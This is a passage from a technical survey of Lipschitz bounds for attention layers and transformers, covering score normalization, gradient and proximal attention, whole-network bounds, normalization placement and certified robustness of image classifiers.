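For n inputs and one output, Dasoulas and colleagues prove a Euclidean bound of e/√n + √8, which does not depend on the size of the inputs or of q. Longer inputs amplify the effect of changes in the weights, but dividing by the largest input norm makes the scores less sensitive by the same factor. The divisor also changes with the input, which adds a second term of the same size. The term e/√n is the direct effect of moving the averaged vectors, and it is small because scores between −1 and 1 keep every weight below e²/n.

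One step of the published proof wrongly assumes that a vector's distance from a weighted average is at most √2 times the greatest length. Two opposite vectors with nearly all the weight on one are a counterexample, since the other's distance from the average is almost twice their length. The weighted variance never exceeds the squared greatest length, and using that fact instead repairs the proof and lowers √8 to 2.

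In a transformer the queries are inputs too. Let u be the Euclidean norm of all the queries together, v the length of the longest key and w the length of the longest value. The score becomes

qᵢ·kⱼ / max(uv, uw, vw).

When there are as many outputs as inputs, the published bound is e^√3 + 2√6, about 10.6, for any number of tokens. Bounding each term of the variance argument separately gives e + 2√2, about 5.5. Both bounds are for changes in the queries, keys and values, so a bound for changes in the tokens also includes the norms of the weight matrices.

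For the tokens (0, R, −R) with unit weights, the slope of the first output stays at 0.80 for every R instead of growing like R². The layer also needs no epsilon. Multiplying every token by the same number leaves the scores unchanged, so the output shrinks to zero along with the input.

This scaling makes attention less selective. With 1,024 queries of equal length, u is 32 times the length of each query, so every score lies between −1/32 and 1/32. A token's largest attention weight is then at most about 6% above its smallest, and the layer does little more than average the sequence.

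In a GAT the restriction is milder, because each neighbourhood has its own divisor and the scores can range from −1 to 1. Nodes in the Cora citation network have about four neighbours on average, and when a node has four, one of them can receive up to 71% of the weight.

#### Deep graph attention networks

Dasoulas and colleagues trained GATs to classify the papers in citation networks. In a 20-layer GAT on Cora, the gradients of the attention weights grew to the order of 10⁸ during training, but they stayed stable with LipschitzNorm. The table gives classification accuracy for deeper and shallower networks, with and without skip connections.

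| Network | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | PubMed, 15 layers | PubMed, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 38.2% | 29.5% | 68.9% | 28.2% |
| With skip connections | 76.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| With LipschitzNorm | 79.4% | 69.3% | 76.4% | 67.2% |
| With both | 80.2% | 69.4% | 77.3% | 68.7% |

Skip connections alone recover most of the lost accuracy, and LipschitzNorm recovers somewhat more. Neither makes very deep networks worthwhile on the ordinary task. On Cora, a two-layer GAT reaches 82.3%, and the best normalized GAT, which has five layers, reaches 83.1%.

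Depth helps when information has to travel farther. Dasoulas and colleagues removed the attributes of every unlabelled paper and chose the best depth for each method. LipschitzNorm raised accuracy from 65.3% to 75.3% on Cora, with 11 layers instead of 4, and from 63.1% to 73.3% on PubMed, with 15 instead of 4. PairNorm, an existing normalization for graph networks, reached 73.8% on Cora and 70.4% on PubMed. On a third network, CiteSeer, PairNorm reached 51.7% and LipschitzNorm 50.9%.

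The proven bound can't by itself explain why these networks train. With four neighbours, the bound is about 4.2 per output, which compounds to more than 10¹⁸ over 30 layers. The bound for a whole graph layer is even larger, because neighbourhoods overlap like pooling windows. Limiting the scores probably helps by keeping typical gradients moderate, well below the worst case.

### A descent step on an energy

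A residual block that takes a small enough gradient step on a convex function has a constant of at most 1. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build attention this way. Let x be the query token and y₁, …, yₙ the tokens it attends to, its context. The layer outputs

x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ Byⱼ, with Pⱼ proportional to exp(xᵀByⱼ).

As before, B is the matrix that determines the scores. Here it also replaces W_V, and the layer subtracts the average instead of adding it. With these two changes, the sum is the gradient with respect to x of the energy

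log Σⱼ exp(xᵀByⱼ),

which is convex in x. Its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance matrix of the vectors Byⱼ under the attention weights. No eigenvalue of that matrix exceeds the largest |Byⱼ|², so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x whenever

0 ≤ η ≤ 2/max |By|²,

where the maximum runs over all the tokens that the input domain allows. The number of tokens doesn't appear, but their size does. Doubling the tokens divides the largest permitted step by four, and on an unbounded domain no positive step is safe unless B is zero.

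#### What the claim holds fixed

The constant of 1 applies when the query moves and the context stays fixed. In self-attention, each token is both a query and part of the context. Suppose a single token x of length at most 1 attends to itself, with B = −I and the full step η = 2. If the context is fixed, the layer only shifts the query, so its constant is 1. But if the context moves with the query, the output is x + 2x = 3x, so the constant is 3.

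Furuya and colleagues prove separately that, for a fixed query, the output is Lipschitz in the context, with a constant they describe only as depending on the domain. They measure changes in the context by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the tokens must move to turn one context into the other. For self-attention in the largest-token norm, the value and key effects give an explicit bound. If the domain is a ball of radius R and the layer takes the full step, its Lipschitz constant is at most 3 + 2/s, where s = ‖B‖R².

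In a deep network, the output domain of one layer is the input domain of the next, so the permitted step must be calculated layer by layer. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that these domains are hard to estimate precisely. A crude estimate uses the fact that no token moves by more than η · max |By|. With B = I, no feed-forward layers and tokens of length at most 1, this guarantees only that token lengths are at most about 14 after fifty layers. The largest step guaranteed to be safe then falls from 2 to about 0.01.

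Using B for the values also restricts what the layer can do, because no permitted step raises the energy, which is a smooth version of the query's highest score. With B = I, the query moves away from the tokens it most resembles. With B = −I, it moves toward a weighted average of the context, but the weights favour tokens that point away from it.

#### What such transformers can approximate

Furuya and colleagues alternate these attention layers with gradient-step feed-forward layers, and add an affine map at the start and a linear readout at the end. They consider functions that map a context and a query to a single number and are 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for some chosen C. They prove that, for any such function on a closed and bounded domain and any desired error, some network of this kind stays within that error of the function at every input and satisfies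 the same two Lipschitz bounds.

The theorem treats the context as a probability distribution, so one network achieves the stated error for contexts of every length. The proof shows that the networks can match suitable values at any two inputs, and that the maximum or minimum of two networks is also a network of this kind. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that these networks can approximate the whole function. The argument doesn't extend to several outputs because vectors have no natural maximum.

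The theorem does not specify the number of layers or the width, and it does not limit the norms of the first and last linear maps. Its networks are defined as those that satisfy the two Lipschitz limits, so a training method would still need a way to enforce those limits.

#### Proximal steps

An implicit step avoids the limit on η. Instead of using the gradient at x, the layer finds the point z that satisfies

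z = x − η∇φ(z),

where φ is the energy. This is the proximal map of φ, and for a convex φ it is 1-Lipschitz for every positive η. To see why, take two inputs x and x′ with outputs z and z′. Then x − x′ equals z − z′ plus η times the difference between the two gradients. For a convex function, that difference never has a negative inner product with z − z′, so ‖x − x′‖ is at least ‖z − z′‖. The cost is an optimization problem in every layer.

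The guarantee for the energy above still covers only the query, because xᵀBy isn't jointly convex in x and y. A 1-Lipschitz map of the whole sequence needs an energy that is jointly convex in all the tokens. According to Furuya and colleagues, the anonymous 2026 paper *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence* builds a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer from convex gradient flows, using proximal maps instead of explicit steps.

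### Limiting the attention a token receives

The factor √n comes from many tokens attending to the same one. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, prevents this with an existing design, the Sinkformer, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix until each sums to 1. Every token then receives a total attention of 1, so averaging the tokens can't increase Euclidean distances. Pethick also normalizes the layer's input and constrains its weights, which makes the whole attention block Lipschitz.

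For tokens of length at most R, the Euclidean constant of such a layer is at most

‖W_V‖ · (1 + 2s).

The value effect is at most ‖W_V‖ because the averaging is nonexpansive. For the other two effects, the rescaling removes the part of each score change that depends only on the row or only on the column. This removal is an orthogonal projection when the squared changes are weighted by the attention weights, so it never makes the change larger. In the earlier example with 1,024 tokens and s = 96, the bound is 193, compared with 3,200 for softmax attention.

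The result assumes that the rescaling has fully converged, and it doesn't help models that generate text. With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, which uses up all the attention it may receive. The second token must then also attend only to itself, and the same holds for every later token, so no information passes between tokens.

### Comparison

The growth rates in the table are for the best Euclidean bounds given here and in the section on L2 attention. "Scaled by weight norms" means the constant is finite for any given weights, but fixing it in advance requires limiting their norms.

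| Layer | Inputs covered | Growth with sequence length | Constraint on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attention | All | √n log n | W_Q = W_K; scaled by weight norms |
| Cosine-similarity attention | All, if ε > 0 | √n (n² as published) | Scaled by weight norms, τ and ν |
| Score normalization, transformer version | All | None, but weights become nearly uniform | Scaled by weight norms |
| Gradient step, query only | Bounded domain | None | B replaces W_V; η ≤ 2/max \|By\|² |
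| Gradient step, whole sequence | Bounded domain | √n | As above; scaled by 1/s |
| Proximal step, query only | All | None | B replaces W_V; any η > 0 |
| Doubly stochastic attention | Bounded or normalized | None | Scaled by weight norms |

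## Bounds for whole transformers

A transformer alternates attention and feed-forward branches, each with a skip connection around it, so the rules for single layers are enough to bound the whole network. But dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only on tokens of limited size, so bounding the whole network requires tracking both how large the tokens can become and how much a change to the input can have grown at each layer. Newhouse and colleagues compute such a bound for transformers without normalization layers, and constrain the weights throughout training to limit it.

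### Computing the bound

Here, the size of a token is the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and the size of a sequence is the size of its largest token. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a token's size. Let a be a proven upper limit on token size and L the Lipschitz bound for the layers covered so far. The embeddings have an RMS of at most 1, so both a and L start at 1.

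Each residual connection averages its input with the output of a block, giving the block a weight α of one over the number of residual connections. It changes the two numbers as follows:

a → (1 − α)a + α · (largest possible block output)

L → (1 − α)L + αL · L_block

For an attention block, write w_Q, w_K, w_V and w_O for the norms of its four matrices. The block divides its scores by d and its output by 3. Its output is therefore at most w_O w_V a/3, and its constant is at most

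L_block = (w_O/3) · (w_Q + w_K + w_V) · max(1, w_V · max(w_Q, w_K) · a²).

A feed-forward block has two matrices, with norms w₁ and w₂, and a GELU divided by its maximum slope, 1.1289. If the block's input has norm at most a, its output has norm at most w₁w₂a/1.1289. The block's Lipschitz constant is at most w₁w₂.

Take a transformer with two layers, so four residual connections and α = 1/4, and let every matrix have norm 2.

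| After | Token size a | Block constant | Bound L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | | 1 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 1.08 | 16 | 4.75 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | 1.77 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 1.92 | 50 | 111 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | 3.14 | 4 | 194 |

Both attention blocks have the same weight norms, but the one in layer 2 has three times the constant because its input tokens may be 1.77 times as large. If every matrix had norm 1 instead, the limit on token size would never exceed 1 and L would stay at 1 for any number of layers.

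The algorithm published by Newhouse and colleagues contains a small error. It divides the feed-forward constant by 1.1289 even though the rescaled GELU already has Lipschitz constant 1. The division is correct when bounding the size of the output, but it makes the Lipschitz bound slightly too low.

The attention rule also covers only one head. The trained models have several heads, divide the scores by the dimension of one head's keys, and constrain each weight matrix as a whole. With H heads, one head's part of a query can have an RMS up to √H times that of the full query, so the term containing a² can be up to H times larger. For four heads, unit weight norms and tokens of size at most 1, the rule gives an attention constant of 1, but the true value can approach 5/3 on long sequences. The smallest published bounds may therefore be somewhat too low, unless the norms are also small within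 each head.

### Constraining the weights during training

The bound is useful only if the weight norms stay small, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. Newhouse and colleagues get their best results with Muon, an optimizer whose weight updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Combined with weight decay of strength λ, this already limits the weights. If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ before a step, then afterwards it is at most

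(1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ.

The common optimizer AdamW gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't control the spectral norm of its updates.

Spectral normalization divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which limits that value but also shrinks all the others. Newhouse and colleagues instead propose the spectral soft cap, which applies x − cx³ and then x + cx³ to every singular value x using only matrix multiplications. For small x, the cubic terms cancel and leave about x − 3c²x⁵, so these values hardly change. They choose c so that the largest singular value shrinks by at least as much as the update could have increased it.

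In 2,400 training runs of small fully connected networks and transformers, Muon gave lower loss and smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two image classifiers both reached 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

### Accuracy and the size of the bound

The smallest transformers predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One with three layers and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. The best loss in the experiment was 1.20, with a bound of 6.02. A published baseline by Andrej Karpathy has a loss of 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may be poorly tuned, and it used a different optimizer. They had to let the weight norms in their own models rise to around 2. If every matrix had reached that limit, the bound would have passed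 2 at the first attention block, so many of the trained norms must have stayed well below the limit.

The larger experiment starts from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2-sized language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The models have 145 million parameters and 24 residual connections. The "cap" in the table is the largest norm allowed for a weight matrix.

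| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Cap 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Cap 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Cap 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Cap 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

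The model with cap 16 matched the baseline but needed 2.8 billion training tokens, four times as many. The same architecture diverged without normalization or a cap, so the cap can keep training stable in place of normalization.

The loss of 5.047 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely next tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The table has no model with a cap between 1 and 8, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a bound of, say, 1,000 would allow at this scale.

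With all norms equal to 1, the recurrence gives a bound of 1, and the model multiplies its final scores by 8, so the overall bound should be 8. The reported bound is 10, probably in part because Newhouse and colleagues run only two iterations of spectral normalization, which lets norms exceed the cap by about 10%.

A bound of 10 in RMS units is also weaker than a bound of 10 in the Euclidean norm for an image classifier. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 output scores and 768 entries per token. If no token moves by more than a Euclidean distance r, the score vector can move by up to 10 · √(50,257/768) · r ≈ 81r. The difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much, so the certified radius for the predicted token is its margin divided by about 114.

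### What the activations reveal about 10²⁶⁴

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be loose, since the largest activation entry in the model with bound 10²⁶⁴ was only 160 on a large batch of text. This evidence is indirect, because a function with small values can still have a steep slope. For example, sin(10⁶x) never exceeds 1 in absolute value but has Lipschitz constant 10⁶.

The baseline's 148,480 isn't evidence of high sensitivity either, because its normalization layers divide out the size of the tokens before each branch. The baseline's bound is listed as infinite, but its Lipschitz constant may also be finite if those layers use a positive epsilon.

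However, the observed activations can be compared with a, the limit on token size that the algorithm uses along the way. If every matrix has norm 16, the recurrence allows tokens with an RMS of about 10²⁰ after 24 residual connections, but no token in the batch can have had an RMS above 160. The limit is therefore at least 10¹⁷ times too large for ordinary text, though unusual inputs might produce larger tokens.

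This matters because attention's constant contains a². With all norms at 16, the recurrence gives a final bound of about 10²⁷⁵, close to the published exponent. The growth of a accounts for 221 of those 275 powers of ten. Proving that no token exceeds 160 would reduce the bound to about 10¹⁰⁷, and proving that none exceeds 1 would reduce it to 10⁵⁴. Better limits on token size would remove most of the exponent, but even with perfect limits the bound would be too large to be useful.

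The size limit gives a stronger guarantee than the Lipschitz bound for almost all input changes. If no final token can be larger than 10²⁰, no two outputs can be more than 2 × 10²⁰ apart. A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives a tighter limit only for input changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁴⁴.

The upper bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeds the true constant by an unknown amount. Searching for inputs with a large Jacobian would give a lower bound on the constant, but Newhouse and colleagues don't report one.

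### LipsFormer as a trained model

The LipsFormer in the table is a language-model version that Newhouse and colleagues built and trained with Muon. When trained with AdamW, which the original vision models use, it reached only 22.7% accuracy. LipsFormer doesn't constrain its weights after initialization, so Newhouse and colleagues computed its bound from the final weight norms.

Its bound of 10¹³⁰ isn't directly comparable with the others because it is in the Euclidean norm and uses the published formula for cosine-similarity attention, which grows with the square of the number of tokens. Newhouse and colleagues also use the head dimension, 128, in place of the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the same formula would give about 10¹⁵¹. The much tighter largest-token bound on cosine attention would lower the total to around 10⁷⁹, if the weight norms are similar.

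Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer to train stably, and it did so on ImageNet. They trained three sizes for 300 epochs without learning-rate warmup and compared them with CSwin, the vision transformer they based LipsFormer on.

| Size | CSwin | LipsFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Small | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| Base | 84.2% | 84.6% |

It is doubtful that the Lipschitz constraint produced the higher accuracy. LipsFormer also adds convolutions to each block, and removing them from the tiny model lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in 100-epoch runs, slightly more than the model's lead over CSwin. The evidence that the constraint stabilizes training is stronger. Adding five epochs of warmup didn't help (81.2% against 81.6% without it), and replacing CenterNorm with LayerNorm prevented convergence.

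The theorem that bounds the network's initial Lipschitz constant by exp(κ) explains less of this than it appears to, because the bound is small only if κ, the largest branch constant, is near 1, and the constant of cosine attention can be in the thousands. Starting the weights at spectral norm 1, as the theorem assumes, gave the same accuracy as the standard Xavier initialization.

### Normalization before or after the sum

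Most transformers keep their normalization layers, which can go in two places. Pre-norm computes x + f(LN(x)), and post-norm computes LN(x + f(x)). The original transformer used post-norm, but deep post-norm networks are hard to train. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) tries to explain this difficulty through their Lipschitz properties. The analysis measures a sequence by the largest RMS among its tokens and assumes a positive epsilon in LayerNorm, fixed weights, and a feed-forward activation with Lipschitz constant 1.

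#### An exact sensitivity for softmax

Suppose every attention score of a token changes by at most a small δ. Emadi calculates exactly how much its attention weights can change in total. If p is the vector of weights and p(S) the total weight of a set S of tokens, the absolute changes add up to at most θδ, where

θ = 4 · max over S of p(S)(1 − p(S)).

The total change is a convex function of the score changes, so in the worst case each score rises or falls by the full δ. Let S be the set of tokens whose scores rise. Each weight pᵢ in S then grows by 2(1 − p(S))pᵢδ, and each weight outside S shrinks by 2p(S)pᵢδ. Adding the absolute values gives a total change of 4p(S)(1 − p(S))δ. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ also divides this total by τ.

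Thus θ is 1 when some set of tokens receives exactly half the weight, and 0 when one token receives all of it. For several heads, with tokens of length at most R, the attention constant is at most

‖W_O‖ · Σ ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 2θR²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/(τ√d)),

where the sum runs over the heads and θ is the largest value for any token in the head. For one head with θ = τ = 1, this is the earlier largest-token bound ‖W_V‖(1 + 2s), with ‖B‖ replaced by ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d. The new factor θ therefore helps only if every token concentrates its attention.

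Emadi finds that trained models don't meet that condition. In language models with 774 million parameters, θ stayed close to 1 throughout training, with either placement of the normalization. Emadi concludes from this that attention never sharpens enough to reduce sensitivity.

That conclusion is too strong, because θ falls well below 1 only when attention is extremely concentrated. θ is at least 8/9 unless a single token receives more than two thirds of the weight. The comparison across layers also uses the 95th percentile of θ, which can be near 1 even if most tokens attend very narrowly. The distinction hardly matters for a worst-case bound, since one widely attending token is enough to keep θ near 1.

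#### Comparing the layer bounds

Let Λ be LayerNorm's constant, and let A and F be the constants of the attention and feed-forward branches without normalization. Emadi bounds a full layer by

(1 + ΛA)(1 + ΛF) for pre-norm, and Λ²(1 + A)(1 + F) for post-norm.

Neither bound depends on the number of tokens or on the layer's position in the network. The bounds are also similar for the two designs. The 774-million-parameter model has 36 layers, 20 heads of 64 entries, and 1,280 entries per token. With unit weight norms, γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵, A is about 6,400 and Λ is 316. The product over all layers is about 10³¹⁷ for pre-norm and 10³²⁸ for post-norm.

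The designs differ more when the branches are small. As A and F approach zero, the pre-norm bound approaches 1, while the post-norm bound approaches Λ², or 100,000 per layer. But a local bound on LayerNorm removes much of this difference. In a post-norm network with γ = 1 and β = 0, x usually comes from an earlier normalization and has a standard deviation close to 1. If the branch output has an RMS of at most r < 1, its sum with x has a standard deviation of at least about 1 − r, so LayerNorm's local Lipschitz constant is at most about 1/(1 − r). With N branches and r = 1/N, the product of these factors is about e, however deep the network is.

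#### Gradients and experiments

Emadi therefore attributes the difference in training to how gradients propagate. The Jacobian of a pre-norm stack is a product of factors I + Jₖ, where Jₖ is the Jacobian of a normalized branch. Expanding the product gives the identity matrix plus other terms, so part of the gradient reaches the early layers unchanged. In a post-norm stack, every path passes through every LayerNorm. The identity term doesn't guarantee a large gradient, since the other terms can cancel it, as they do when the branch is −x.

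In post-norm networks, the gradient can decay because LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation compounds across layers. If a branch's output has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with x, their sum has variance 2, so each normalization divides the gradient along the skip connections by √2. Over the model's 72 branches, this part of the gradient shrinks to about 10⁻¹¹ of its size. The paper also attributes the decay to LayerNorm removing certain directions, such as the token's mean, but removing the mean again has no further effect.

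In three training runs for each design, the gradients behaved as predicted. Pre-norm gradients varied smoothly across the layers, while post-norm gradients nearly vanished in layers 1 to 30 and spiked near the output. The final losses were 51.45 for pre-norm and 61.15 for post-norm. These are too high to be losses per token, since guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary gives 10.8. They may be sums over the 16 small batches in each training step, which would make the losses per token 3.2 and 3.8.

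DeepNorm, a scaling method that has made it possible to train post-norm transformers with more than 1,000 layers, scales weights by roughly N^(−1/4) for N layers. Emadi derives this exponent from the four matrices multiplied together in the score-dependent part of the attention bound. If each has norm N^(−1/4), the product of their norms is 1/N, and N such contributions stay bounded. But the bound also contains the value term ‖W_O‖‖W_V‖, which shrinks only to 1/√N. Over N layers, this term alone allows growth of about exp(√N), or 5 × 10¹³ for 1,000 layers. The argument therefore explains the exponent only if the score-dependent part dominates.

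### Certified transformers

Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. The second claim makes most sense for certificates based on a Lipschitz bound, because randomized smoothing also works for transformers. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, treating the network as a black box. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

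Several papers come close to being counterexamples:

- Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, report the best certified robustness so far for a transformer-based architecture. But their network is a Lipschitz version of ShiftViT, which replaces attention with shifts of some channels to neighbouring positions.
- *CertViT* (2023) presents a method for certifying pre-trained vision transformers and reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods, including at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10. That comparison uses custom networks from earlier work on certification, so it isn't evidence about networks with attention.
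- *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) multiplies the features of a 1-Lipschitz network by random numbers between 0 and 1, which it calls attention noise. The numbers don't depend on the features, so this avoids the difficulty of real attention. For any fixed draw, the multiplication has a constant of at most 1, although the paper gives 2.

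For text, replacing, inserting or deleting characters or words is a more natural threat than a small movement of the embeddings. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance, so its certified radius is a number of edits.

#### LipNeXt

The largest Lipschitz-certified image classifiers borrow from transformers but leave out attention. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) omits it because there is no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant. The network instead exchanges information between positions by shifting a small share of the channels one step in each direction, wrapping around at the edges. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly.

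They prove that no other convolution applied to each channel separately does this: with wrap-around edges, it preserves distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. (The theorem needs the kernel to be at most about half as wide as the image. On a row of four pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves distances.)

Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them and undoes the multiplication. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. Every step has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product bound for the network is 1 at any depth. The table gives ImageNet results. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier convolutional designs.

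| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | | |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | | |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter network is only half a point ahead of a BRONet, which is less than a twentieth of its size but trained on additional generated images. The gain at radius 1 is larger, but LiResNet is the only earlier design in that comparison. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% accuracy, with certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

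Increasing width has improved certified accuracy more than increasing depth. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at width 2,048 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

These certificates assume that the matrices are exactly orthogonal. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, approximates the matrix exponential in its updates, and restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The 32-layer network multiplies by 96 such matrices, so if each stretched distances by 0.1%, the constant would be about 1.10 and the true radii would be 9% smaller than the certified ones.

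Mistakes in certification code can do much more damage. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who exploited flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-based method. The code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although most of them had adversarial examples within that distance.
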